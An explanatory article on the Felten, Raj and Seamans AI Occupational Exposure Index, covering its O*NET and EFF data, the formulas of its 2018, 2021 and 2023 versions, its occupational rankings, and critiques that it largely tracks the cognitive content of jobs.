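# The AI Occupational Exposure Index of Felten, Raj and Seamans

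## The data behind the index and its first version in 2018

The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) scores several hundred US occupations by how closely the abilities they require are related to a list of AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and language modeling. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, created the index with Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, both then at New York University's Stern School of Business. Their first version appeared in 2018, the standard version in 2021 and a version for language modeling alone in 2023. Researchers use the scores to identify the kinds of work most closely related to what AI does before studying how AI will affect workers.

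Felten, Raj and Seamans call what their index measures "exposure". *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), their paper on the standard version, describes the measure as "how likely it is that the occupation is exposed to AI in some way", which is circular. The calculation is more specific and treats exposure as the extent to which the abilities an occupation requires are related to AI applications. The score doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, so a translator who loses work to software has the same exposure as one who gets through twice as much with it.

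Earlier research gave Felten, Raj and Seamans little ground for assuming that AI would either replace workers or assist them. Their 2017 conference draft of the first version, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, cites one study that found no effect of robots on labor and another that found job losses. Forecasts of replacement also varied widely. Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerization, while a later study for the OECD, which started from the same classification of tasks but allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation, arrived at 9%. The data behind the index could not have settled the question, because they cover what jobs demand and how well software does on tests, and an employer could use the same software to replace a worker or to assist one.

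### O*NET's abilities

The index takes its job descriptions from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database on the content and requirements of occupations. O*NET's *Abilities* file has ratings of 52 abilities for 910 occupations. O*NET sorts the abilities into 21 cognitive ones (such as written comprehension and deductive reasoning), 10 psychomotor (such as manual dexterity and reaction time), 9 physical (such as stamina and static strength) and 12 sensory (such as near vision and depth perception).

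An ability is something a worker must be capable of, while a task is something the worker does. Completing a client's tax return is a task that draws on abilities such as written comprehension and facility with numbers, as do thousands of other tasks. O*NET collects the two kinds of information from different people. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025) explain in *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* that people who hold the job rate its tasks because they know the daily work. Eight trained analysts rate the abilities because they better understand what each ability means and have no reason to inflate the demands of the job. The analysts agree closely, with a median reliability of 0.98 against a target of 0.80. Some of that agreement arises because, for most occupations, they can see the average ratings from an earlier round.

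Most other measures of AI and work start from tasks. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies for the O*NET program. Only four worked through abilities or skills, and three of those four used an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Starting from abilities takes less work. O*NET lists roughly 20,000 tasks, most of them specific to one occupation, but it describes every occupation with the same 52 abilities, so a researcher who has linked AI to those abilities can score the whole labor market. However, abilities are less closely connected than tasks to the work itself. Software that identifies objects in photographs is clearly related to human vision, but that doesn't mean it can do any particular thing that a pilot or a surgeon uses vision for.

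Each ability has two ratings in each occupation. Importance runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Level, which is how much of the ability the job requires, runs from 0 to 7. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which O*NET classes as a skill but rates on the same two scales. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but the level is 70 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals on a version of the scale that runs to 100. For chief executives, Felten and colleagues report an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88 for oral comprehension, compared with 1 and 0 for static strength.

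Felten, Raj and Seamans call the second rating "prevalence", which suggests how often a worker uses an ability, but O*NET's scale does not measure frequency. The scale's reference points also differ between abilities, so a 4 in stamina is not equivalent to a 4 in deductive reasoning. The index nevertheless adds the ratings across abilities as if they were on a common scale.

### The EFF's benchmark collection

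The information on AI comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) of EFF collected published results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. EFF wanted to separate hype from real progress and to learn which types of AI called for attention on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts", not to study employment. It took its figures from blog posts, review articles and websites that tracked single fields, and used the research literature to fill gaps.

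The collection has three layers. The first consists of problems, which are broad capabilities such as image classification. Each problem has metrics, usually tests on a fixed set of data. The best-known metric for image classification was ImageNet, a contest closely watched from 2010 to 2017. Each metric has measurements, which are the scores that particular systems reached on particular dates. The problems became the AI applications of the index. Some of them, like playing Atari games, seem to have little to do with any workplace, and were included because AI researchers had made tests of them.

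Coverage was very uneven. Speech recognition and image classification had years of comparable results. Conversation had the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest whose questions changed each time, so its scores could not show a steady trend. Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from a description "a very unsolved problem" and knew of one good dataset for it, which tested whether a system could write the code for cards in two fantasy card games. The EFF stopped updating the collection after 2017 and now keeps the page as an archive. All three versions of the index take their AI categories from the collection.

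### How the 2018 version worked

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the first version of the index in 2018 in a four-page paper, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*. The longer conference draft, dated December 21, 2017, describes the method most fully, and every number in the rest of this section comes from it unless another source is named. The draft uses "skills" for the same 52 items that the published paper calls "abilities".

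The EFF had eight metrics for image recognition alone, each with its own scale, so Felten and colleagues first rescaled the metrics to make them comparable. For each metric, they then estimated a rate of progress with a logarithmic function of the error rate. They publish no formula, but logarithms are usually used so that equal proportional improvements count equally. A fall in errors from 40% to 20% then counts as much as a fall from 4% to 2%. They combined the metrics within each of 16 categories into a single rate of progress, and nine of these rates were above zero.

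| AI category | Rate of progress in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.2710 |
| Image recognition | 0.2300 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.1890 |
| Visual question answering | 0.1490 |
| Generating images | 0.0925 |
| Speech recognition | 0.0810 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.0180 |
| Language modeling | 0.0127 |
| Translation | 0.0091 |

The authors set the other seven to zero because the EFF had little or no information on past progress in them. These were video recognition, conversation, two kinds of technical problem solving, generating computer programs, automated hacking, and pedestrian detection for self-driving vehicles. The zeros reflect a lack of data, but they affect the calculation in the same way as no progress would.

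Felten, Raj and Seamans then linked the 16 categories of AI to the 52 human abilities in a matrix. They filled it in using their own best estimates and the help of "a number of computer science PhD students". They called the result rudimentary and planned to replace it with a survey of academic experts. The 2021 version uses a survey of online gig workers instead. To calculate the effect of recent AI progress on each ability, they multiplied each link by the rate of progress in its category and added the results across the categories.

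The last step went from abilities to occupations. The authors weighted the effect on each ability by its importance and level in the occupation and summed over all 52. The draft describes this in words. If the weight is the product of the two ratings, as it is in the 2021 version, the score of occupation *k* is

score(*k*) = Σⱼ [ L(*j,k*) × I(*j,k*) × Σᵢ r(*i*) × m(*i,j*) ]

where *i* runs over the AI categories and *j* over the abilities, L and I are level and importance, r is the rate of progress, and m is the link in the matrix. The units are arbitrary, so a score means something only beside the scores of other occupations. Because the formula is a plain sum, it also favors occupations that call for many different abilities, a bias that the authors corrected in 2021.

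The rates strongly influenced the result. Real-time video games and image recognition account for nearly half of their total, and language modeling for about 1%. An ability linked to video games would gain 21 times as much as one linked equally strongly to language modeling. This gap probably doesn't come entirely from differences in the speed of progress, because the benchmarks measure very different things (points in an Atari game, the predictability of the next word in a text), and putting them on one scale takes judgment. The rates also measure recent change, not how capable AI already was. Abstract strategy games received only 0.0180, although Eckersley and Nasser regarded that field as largely solved at a superhuman level.

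Felten, Raj and Seamans simulated advances in one kind of AI at a time, with the others held still, and found that the ranking of occupations depended on which kind advanced. For real-time video games, the most affected occupations included airline pilots, surgeons and firefighters, and proofreaders were among the ten least affected. For speech recognition, physicists and air traffic controllers came first, and firefighters dropped out of the top ten. Food service and cleaning jobs stayed near the bottom for most kinds of advance. With the measured rates from all the categories combined, airline pilots came first, followed by physicists and surgeons, and telemarketers came second from last.

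### How well the first version did in its checks

To check whether the scores tracked anything real, the authors compared them with planned changes to the US government's definitions of occupations. The government was revising its occupational classification for 2018, for the first time since 2010. The authors reasoned that if AI had changed some jobs in the meantime, those jobs should be more likely to need a new definition. Three of the ten highest-scoring occupations were due for one (airline pilots, commercial pilots and surgeons), and none of the ten lowest were. Across all occupations, the correlation between the score and a scheduled change was 0.0735 (p = 0.0412).

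A correlation of 0.07 is very weak, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Its square gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, which is about half of one percent. The result passes the conventional 5% test of significance because the sample is large. The two published figures imply about 770 occupations, enough to distinguish even a faint pattern from chance. A correlation does not depend on units, so the coefficient can be taken at face value, although Felten and colleagues thought its size hard to interpret because their score has arbitrary units. Because a definition either changes or does not, even a very good predictor would have a correlation below 1, but 0.07 is far below that limit.

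The check was also indirect, because an occupation's definition can need correcting for many reasons unrelated to AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the revision began in 2014 with a call for comments on proposals to correct, change or combine selected occupations and to add new ones.

The authors then compared the scores with the labor market between 2010 and 2016. They found no significant correlation with employment, and a correlation of -0.1682 with what the draft calls "annual wages". This phrase is ambiguous, but it almost certainly means the change in wages rather than their level. The sentence before it is about changes in employment or wages, and the authors later suggest that AI "may depress wages in affected occupations". A negative correlation with wage levels would also be odd when surgeons, dentists and pilots rank at the top and cleaners and dining room attendants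 at the bottom. If so, pay grew somewhat more slowly in high-scoring occupations, though the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in wage changes.

In *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) used a revised measure and reported a small rise in wages, rather than the earlier fall, in the occupations that AI affected. They again found no change in employment. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2020), in *AI and Jobs*, also used the revised measure and found no discernible relationship with wages or employment at the level of occupations.

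In the published paper, Felten and colleagues give the period as 2010 to 2015, a year shorter than in the draft. The estimates may therefore have changed, and the draft's figures should not be treated as the published ones. The abstract mentions the comparison with official occupational descriptions as the check on the method, but does not mention wages or employment.

By 2021 Felten, Raj and Seamans were calling the first version "backward-looking", because it scored occupations by what AI had achieved in a particular period. They dropped the rates of progress and gave every application equal weight. The new list kept the nine categories with a rate above zero, added the recognition of instrumental music, and left out the seven categories with a rate of zero, including computer programming.

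## How the 2021 and 2023 scores are calculated

The 2021 index combines a survey on how ten AI applications relate to O*NET's 52 abilities with O*NET's ratings of how much each occupation requires those abilities. It does not use the rates of progress. The 2023 version repeats the calculation with the same survey but counts only one application, language modeling.

### The ten applications and the survey

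Felten and colleagues selected ten applications in which the EFF had recorded progress since 2010, because they expected these to grow fastest and to come into use in the medium term. After talking to AI experts, they concluded that the ten covered the most common and most likely uses of AI, though not every possible one. Their definitions of the applications follow the EFF's.

| AI application | What it covers |
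|---|---|
| Abstract strategy games | Playing games such as chess, go or checkers at a high level |
| Real-time video games | Playing video games of increasing complexity at a high level |
| Image recognition | Identifying the objects in a still image |
| Visual question answering | Recognizing events, relationships and context in a still image |
| Image generation | Creating complex images |
| Reading comprehension | Answering simple reasoning questions about a text |
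| Language modeling | Modeling, predicting or imitating human language |
| Translation | Turning text in one language into another |
| Speech recognition | Turning spoken language into text |
| Instrumental track recognition | Recognizing instrumental music |

Felten, Raj and Seamans linked these applications to abilities by surveying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays its users for small online tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2022), which reused the results in a study of 23 countries, describes the survey as it stood in 2019, with nine applications. For each application, 200 people answered whether it could be used for a certain ability, for example whether image recognition could be used for peripheral vision. The relatedness score is the share who said yes, so 120 of the 200 would give a score of 0.6. The 2021 matrix adds instrumental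 track recognition, which brings it to 520 scores, one for each pairing of an application with an ability.

A share of this kind measures how many people see a connection, not how strong they think it is. An application that everyone considered slightly useful for an ability would score 1, while one that half the respondents considered revolutionary and the other half useless would score 0.5. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If all 200 people answered for every ability, a score of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.07, and some of these errors cancel out when the index adds the scores.

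### Averaging over abilities

The first formula adds up the relatedness scores of each ability to give its ability-level exposure:

A(*j*) = Σᵢ x(*i,j*)

Here x(*i,j*) is the relatedness score between application *i* and ability *j*. An ability that scored 0.5 for all ten applications would have an exposure of 5, and the highest possible value is 10.

The second formula uses these values to score each occupation *k*:

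AIOE(*k*) = Σⱼ [ A(*j*) × L(*j,k*) × I(*j,k*) ] / Σⱼ [ L(*j,k*) × I(*j,k*) ]

L is O*NET's level rating divided by its maximum of 7, and I is the importance rating divided by its maximum of 5. Both ratings come from the May 2020 O*NET release. The product of L and I is the ability's weight in the occupation. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a weight of about 0.63 (4.88/7 × 4.5/5), and static strength has a weight of 0 because its level is 0.

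Dividing the level and importance ratings by their maxima has no effect on the score, although Felten and colleagues do it so that the two count equally. The division makes every weight 35 times smaller in both the numerator and the denominator, so the 35 cancels out. Using both ratings also makes little difference, because they are so closely correlated that either one alone gives largely the same scores.

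Dividing by the sum of the weights turns the total into a weighted average, which corrects the 2018 version's bias toward occupations that need many abilities. An invented example with only two abilities shows the difference. The first has an exposure of 6 and the second has an exposure of 2.

| Invented job | Weight of first ability | Weight of second ability | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
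| Broad job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.00 |
| Narrow job | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 5.43 |

The broad job has the higher total (0.6 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8), but its weights add up to 1.2, so its average is 4. The narrow job has a total of 3.8 and weights that add up to 0.7, so its average is higher, at 5.43.

Felten, Raj and Seamans justify the correction with the example of surgeons and physicists. Ranked by total, surgeons are third among all occupations, 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, and physicists are fourth, at 3.14. Surgeons need a broad range of cognitive, physical, psychomotor and sensory abilities, while physicists rely on a smaller set that is mostly cognitive. After the division, physicists fall to 61st, still 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and surgeons fall to 387th, in the middle of the ranking and just below the mean.

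The correction removes the advantage of broad jobs, but it also means that a job can score high because it needs little of the less exposed abilities. In the invented example, both jobs need the highly exposed ability equally, and the narrow job scores higher only because it needs less of the other one. Similarly, a surgeon's score would rise if operations no longer required manual dexterity, even if AI had become no more useful for the rest of the work.

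The average also depends only on the mix of abilities a job needs, not on how demanding the job is overall. A third job with weights of 0.2 and 0.2 would need far less of both abilities than the broad job and would still score 4. This may help explain why judges and procurement clerks rank sixth and seventh in 2021, although a judge's job may demand much more.

### From occupations to industries and counties

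O*NET divides some occupations into specialties that other labor statistics combine. Felten and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of 832 detailed occupations to get scores for 774 broader ones, which match the six-digit codes of the government's Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Each specialty counts equally in the average, regardless of how many people work in it.

Felten, Raj and Seamans then standardized the results by subtracting the mean across occupations and dividing by the standard deviation. About half of the occupations therefore have negative scores. They point out that a negative score means below-average exposure, not that exposure itself can be negative. Because the mean counts each occupation once, however many people work in it, zero is the score of the average occupation, not the average worker.

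The AI Industry Exposure (AIIE) is the average AIOE of an industry's occupations, weighted by how many people the industry employed in each of them in 2019:

AIIE(*n*) = Σₖ [ AIOE(*k*) × e(*k,n*) ] / Σₖ e(*k,n*)

where e(*k,n*) is the number of people in occupation *k* who work in industry *n*. Financial investment, accounting, insurance and legal services have the highest scores. Support services for crop production have the lowest, followed by building services such as cleaning.

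A county's AI Geographic Exposure (AIGE) is the average of its industries' exposure scores, weighted by the county's employment in each industry. Urban counties generally score higher than rural ones, with high values between Boston and Washington and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several counties in mostly rural Iowa also score fairly high. The calculation assumes that an industry has the same mix of occupations everywhere, so a county with a bank's headquarters and a county with only its branches receive the same banking score, although the headquarters probably employs more analysts and the branches more tellers.

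The published scores use 2010 SOC codes, which makes them harder to combine with newer data. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied the same formulas to robots and compared their results with the AIOE on 682 of its 774 codes, because the other 92 were out of use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, instead uses a conversion table to translate the old codes into new ones.

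### The language-modeling version

In 2023, the authors adapted the index to the arrival of ChatGPT. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, put a weight α on each application:

A(*j*) = Σᵢ α(*i*) × x(*i,j*)

In the 2021 version, every weight is 1. The 2023 version keeps a weight of 1 for language modeling and sets the other nine to 0, so an ability's exposure is its relatedness score for language modeling. The second formula stays the same. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) uses the same method for image generation. *AIOE and Related Datasets* (Felten, Raj and Seamans) provides the matrix and the code, so other researchers can try different weights.

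Felten and colleagues present the 2023 version as a way to account for recent advances in language modeling, but they did no new survey and kept language modeling's weight and relatedness scores unchanged. Respondents supplied those relatedness scores before the journal accepted the 2021 paper in April of that year, well over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 scores therefore rely on opinions that people held when few of them had used a language model.

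The two versions are closely connected. Because the calculation consists of sums, it makes no difference whether one adds up the applications first or averages over the abilities first. If w(*j,k*) stands for the weight L(*j,k*) × I(*j,k*), each application *i* has its own score for occupation *k*:

S(*i,k*) = Σⱼ [ x(*i,j*) × w(*j,k*) ] / Σⱼ w(*j,k*)

Before standardizing, the 2021 score is the sum of these scores for all ten applications, S(1,*k*) + … + S(10,*k*), and the 2023 score is the one for language modeling alone. The standardized versions correlate at 0.979, so including the other nine applications barely changes the order of occupations.

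Standardizing also removes any trace of general progress in AI. Suppose that a new survey found every relatedness score to be twice as high as before. Each occupation's score would double, but so would the mean and the standard deviation:

(2 × score − 2 × mean) / (2 × standard deviation) = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Multiplying every relatedness score by the same factor leaves the standardized scores unchanged, so only uneven progress, which raises some relatedness scores proportionally more than others, can change the index. Other researchers have since built a dynamic index that includes the rates of progress again.

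Because the scores are standardized, the weight of 1 for language modeling in the 2023 version is arbitrary, and a weight of 5 or 100 would produce the same scores. Comparing the two versions can show which occupations are more exposed to language modeling than to the ten applications as a whole, but not whether any occupation's exposure has increased.

### Objections to the design

All of the index's information about AI comes from the survey, so critics have focused on its respondents. In the working-paper version of their study, *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021), Georgieff and Hyee call it a potential weakness that the respondents' backgrounds are unknown and that they may not be AI experts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that general perceptions may oversimplify what jobs require. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues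 (2026) write that experts' ratings can also be subjective and hard to reproduce.

Felten and colleagues rebuilt the matrix using only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering, and found that it stayed consistent. A lack of education or technical training is therefore unlikely to have distorted the results. The consistency is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because an engineering degree does not make someone an expert on AI, and people with and without one may share the same impression of what AI does.

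Seamans has since tried a different source of ratings. For the robotics index, Sartor and colleagues had a language model rate how closely each robot capability relates to each ability on a scale from 0 to 4. They assigned the model four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist, averaged 20 ratings per pair, and checked the results against a human survey. Unlike a yes-or-no question, the scale can distinguish weak connections from strong ones. The ratings still rely on general impressions, here drawn from the model's training data.

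Weighting the ten applications equally gives chess as much influence on an ability's exposure as language modeling, and it makes the result depend on how the EFF divided up the field. Three of the ten applications concern still images. If the EFF had treated image recognition and visual question answering as a single category, images would have counted for less. Felten, Raj and Seamans acknowledge that these two overlap. They chose equal weights for simplicity and because they saw no way of choosing others that would not be arbitrary. They also report that the scores remain largely consistent with alternative sets of applications, since all ten are most related to cognitive and sensory abilities.

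The consistency is good evidence that the exact weights matter little to the ranking. But leaving out an application is a weak test if similar ones remain. In the robotics index, dropping any one of the 16 capabilities left the ranking of occupations largely unchanged, but Sartor and colleagues found that manipulation as a whole contributed 2.5 times as much as its four capabilities did separately. Removing image recognition from the AIOE could understate the role of images in the same way, because image generation and visual question answering would remain.

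The alternative sets also come from the same ten applications, so they provide no information about uses of AI outside that list. The most important omission is writing software. By 2022, Georgieff and Hyee had named computer programming among the areas of impressive recent progress. Fenoaltea and colleagues compared occupations with the products of AI startups and found that data scientists and managers of computer systems were among the most targeted, partly because their work involves programming.

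Software developers still receive a score, because the index rates their jobs through general abilities such as deductive reasoning. Adding an eleventh application for programming might not change the ranking much. If survey respondents linked it mainly to cognitive abilities, as they did the other ten, developers would move up only slightly, along with other mostly cognitive occupations, and the index would barely reflect one of the largest changes in what AI can do.

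Adding up the applications also assumes that each has an independent effect, although many products combine them. For example, software that interprets a live conversation with a foreign customer needs both speech recognition and translation, and is more useful than either alone. Felten and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it infeasible to model every possible interaction. Pairs alone would have required 2,340 more relatedness scores (45 pairs for each of 52 abilities), and larger combinations would have required many more. The simplification is harder to defend now than in 2021 because a single AI model can now handle text, speech and images.

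As a last check, Felten, Raj and Seamans tested how revisions to O*NET's job descriptions affect the index and found that scores stay fairly consistent over the short to medium term. This helps researchers compare occupations over several years. But the scores are stable partly because O*NET's analysts have access to earlier ratings. Even a fully up-to-date O*NET would not change an occupation's score if AI took over some of its tasks and the remaining ones drew on the same abilities to the same extent.

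## Which occupations score highest, and whether the scores measure AI

Office and professional jobs have the highest scores in the 2021 index, and physically demanding jobs have the lowest. In 2023, Felten, Raj and Seamans calculated separate scores for language modeling and image generation. University teaching jobs score high for language modeling, while design and engineering jobs score high for image generation. *Occupational Exposure to AI* (Seamans, 2024) lists the two 2023 rankings side by side in a table. All the teachers in the table work in postsecondary education.

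| Rank | Highest in 2021 (ten applications) | Highest for language modeling | Highest for image generation | Lowest in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counselors | Telemarketers | Interior designers | Dancers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | English teachers | Architects | Fitness trainers |
| 3 | Actuaries | Foreign language teachers | Chemical engineers | Painters' and plasterers' helpers |
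| 4 | Purchasing agents | History teachers | Art directors | Rebar workers |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Law teachers | Astronomers | Textile and garment pressers |
| 6 | Judges | Philosophy and religion teachers | Mechanical drafters | Bricklayers' and tile setters' helpers |
| 7 | Procurement clerks | Sociology teachers | Mining and geological engineers | Dining room attendants |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | Political science teachers | Civil engineers | Fence erectors |
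| 9 | Mathematicians | Criminal justice teachers | Commercial and industrial designers | Roofers' helpers |
| 10 | Judicial law clerks | Sociologists | Film and video editors | Slaughterers and meat packers |

Roofers rank 20th from the bottom. Most of the jobs at the top require a degree, but procurement clerks rank seventh and credit authorizers and clerks rank 15th, because the index doesn't account for how demanding a job is overall.

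Exact ranks near the top mean little, because the scores there are very close together. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list a score of 1.53 for genetic counselors and 1.49 for procurement clerks. Physicists, in 61st place, have 1.35, so less than a fifth of a standard deviation separates first place from 61st. These small gaps also explain why the top of the list could change so much in 2023 while the scores as a whole hardly moved. Only four occupations (judges, history teachers, arbitrators and clinical psychologists) are in the top twenty of both the 2021 and the language-modeling rankings.

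### Two pairs of occupations

Felten and colleagues compare surgeons with slaughterers to explain which abilities raise a score. Both jobs involve cutting tissue and require manual dexterity, finger dexterity and a steady arm and hand. But surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of the 2021 index, while slaughterers are at the 2nd. The difference comes from cognitive abilities such as deductive reasoning, ordering information and noticing that something is wrong, which are very important for surgeons but not for slaughterers.

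Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the total weight for both accountants and mathematical technicians, compared with 56.8% in the median occupation. Yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of AI exposure, while mathematical technicians are at the 68th. Felten and colleagues trace the gap to the remaining 20%. Sensory abilities such as vision and hearing make up 90.6% of that remainder for accountants and 52.6% for the technicians, or about 18% and 11% of the total weight.

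| Occupation | Cognitive | Sensory | Physical and psychomotor | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 80.0% | 18.1% | 1.9% | 99th |
| Mathematical technicians | 80.0% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 68th |

Survey respondents saw AI as more strongly connected to sensory abilities than to physical or psychomotor ones, so the accountants' mix of abilities has a higher average. If this explains the whole gap, a difference of less than 8% of the total weight moves an occupation by 31 percentile points. But part of the gap could come from the cognitive 80%, because two jobs with the same cognitive share can rely on different cognitive abilities.

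### Pay, education and demographics

Higher-paid occupations tend to have higher scores. Felten and colleagues matched their language-modeling scores to 2021 wages for 708 occupations, sorted the occupations by score into 20 bins of about 35 each, and plotted each bin's average score against its wages. They found what they call a strong positive correlation for both mean and median wages.

Binning hides how much individual occupations differ from the trend, because high and low wages within a bin cancel out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the index with the logarithm of median wages for individual occupations and found a correlation of 0.54, which is substantial but accounts for only 29% of the variation in wages. If the relationship is a straight line with occupations scattered evenly around it, averaging them in groups of 35 would raise the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.97.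 The 20 binned points can therefore fall almost exactly on a line even if many occupations are far from it. Surgeons, for example, are among the best-paid workers but have an average score.

Exposure also rises with pay in measures other than the AIOE. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) divides workers into five groups by the median wage of their occupation and finds this pattern under every version of its measure. Older measures meant to predict automation in general gave the opposite result. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a correlation of -0.56 between wages and the automation risks that Frey and Osborne estimated.

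In their April 2023 paper on generative AI, Felten and colleagues found that exposure to language modeling and image generation also rises with the education an occupation requires and with how much it relies on creative abilities. Exposure is higher in occupations with larger shares of women, white workers and Asian workers, and lower in those with larger shares of Black and Hispanic workers. The calculation does not use sex or race, so these patterns arise from who works in which occupation.

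Exposure to language modeling and exposure to image generation vary differently across occupations, and a single figure for "generative AI" can hide this. The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence, Accessible Data* (2025) applies the 2023 scores to college majors through the jobs that graduates hold. Majors with a larger share of women have much lower exposure to image generation and slightly higher exposure to language modeling. This fits the rankings, where engineers and drafters score high for image generation.

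### The check against job postings

Felten and colleagues examine the highest- and lowest-scoring occupations as a "gut check". They count the white-collar pattern as some support for the method because it agrees with what scientists believe about AI. But the scores come from survey respondents' beliefs about AI, so agreement with common opinion is a weak test.

In Appendix C of the 2021 paper, Felten, Raj and Seamans compare the scores with online job advertisements collected by Burning Glass Technologies. They report a strong positive correlation between an occupation's score and its use of AI skills. This is better evidence because the advertisements come from employers, not from O*NET or the survey.

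The correlation could also arise simply because the AIOE tracks how cognitive a job is. Employers usually ask for AI skills when they want someone to build or run AI systems, and that work is highly cognitive, so any index of cognitive work would probably correlate with postings that ask for those skills. A stronger test would be whether, among equally cognitive occupations, those with higher AIOE scores use more AI.

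### Whether the index measures AI or cognitive work

In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that the AIOE largely lacks construct validity (the extent to which a measure captures what it is named after) because it relabels the cognitive content of jobs as exposure to AI. His analysis covers 773 occupations.

Rai first examined whether the index's AI applications differ. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measures that captures the most variation. A single component accounts for about 88% of the variation across the applications, so chess, translation and image recognition all produce nearly the same ranking of occupations. The 2021 and 2023 scores correlate at 0.979 for the same reason, since replacing ten similar rankings with one of them changes little.

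That component closely follows the divide between mental and manual work. The AIOE correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and at -0.91 with an index of manual ability, so it tracks how little a job depends on manual work slightly more closely than how much it depends on mental work. It correlates at only -0.33 with Autor and Dorn's Routine Task Intensity index, a standard measure of how routine a job is.

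Rai then tested how the scores relate to wages. Occupations with higher scores tend to pay more, but when he controls for cognitive content, those with higher scores tend to pay less than equally cognitive occupations with lower scores. Controlling for routine work barely changes the original link between higher scores and higher pay. Other researchers had linked AI exposure to a widening of wage gaps before ChatGPT, but this widening also shrinks almost to zero when he controls for cognitive content.

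In their 2021 paper, Felten, Raj and Seamans call the presence of cognitive abilities "the primary driver" of the AIOE and present this as a finding about AI. They reason that AI is mostly software that processes information, so it should affect mental work more than physical work. If they are right, a valid index of AI exposure must correlate strongly with cognitive content, and the 0.85 correlation does not prove that the AIOE fails to measure AI exposure.

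Evidence from outside the index supports their premise. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, found that AI was most applicable to knowledge work, such as computing and mathematics, and to office support and sales. Accounting is also plainly closer to what language models do than roofing or dancing is. The broad division between office work and manual work is therefore probably right, but drawing it did not require a survey about AI.

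The index may not distinguish well between cognitive jobs. An OECD measure compares AI's capabilities with what occupations require in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. By this measure, current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing, administrative work and other tasks that people can reduce to explicit rules. A procurement clerk should therefore probably be more exposed than a judge, but the AIOE puts them next to each other.

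The index contains some information beyond the common component. Rai's 88% leaves 12%, which is enough to rank interior designers first for image generation and telemarketers first for language modeling. But the 2021 scores add all ten applications together, which cancels out much of what is specific to each.

Rai's wage result is also less damaging than it first appears. The cognitive index accounts for 72% of the variation in the AIOE (the square of their 0.85 correlation), so only the other 28% can contribute to an estimate that holds cognitive content constant. Controlling for the manual index instead would leave 17%. Other things equal, this loss makes the margin of error about 1.9 times as large with the cognitive control and 2.4 times as large with the manual one. Errors in the survey and in O*NET's ratings also make up a larger share of the remaining variation.

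The reversed sign shows that the original correlation with wages is poor evidence about AI, since cognitive work paid well long before AI could do any of it. It does not show that exposure to AI lowers pay or that the index contains no information about AI, because if AI affects jobs mainly through their cognitive content, the control removes part of the real relationship too. The overlap between AI exposure and cognitive work also complicates studies that use the index to explain what happened to workers. If office hiring slows for an unrelated reason, high-scoring occupations will suffer most, and researchers cannot separate this from an effect of AI using the scores alone.

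In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu runs a similar test with working conditions in place of wages. Yu built an index of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion, and found that jobs with higher AIOE scores have better conditions. Adjusting for physical demands, required preparation and wages makes the link much weaker across the same 736 occupations. For the AIOE, the link remains statistically distinguishable from zero, so these three characteristics do not account for the whole index. The remaining link could still reflect finer differences in physical work rather than anything specific to AI.

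### Agreement with other measures

Researchers often defend an exposure index by showing that it agrees with other indices. They usually compare it with the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, who asked people and the language model GPT-4 whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Rai finds a correlation of 0.86 between these ratings and the AIOE.

The two measures use different methods, but both take their descriptions of jobs from O*NET, so, as Yu points out, they are not wholly independent sources. The AIOE uses the database's information on abilities, and Eloundou and colleagues use its information on tasks, but a job that needs reasoning and writing will appear cognitive in both. Any two measures that rank mental work above manual work will largely agree, even if both are wrong about AI.

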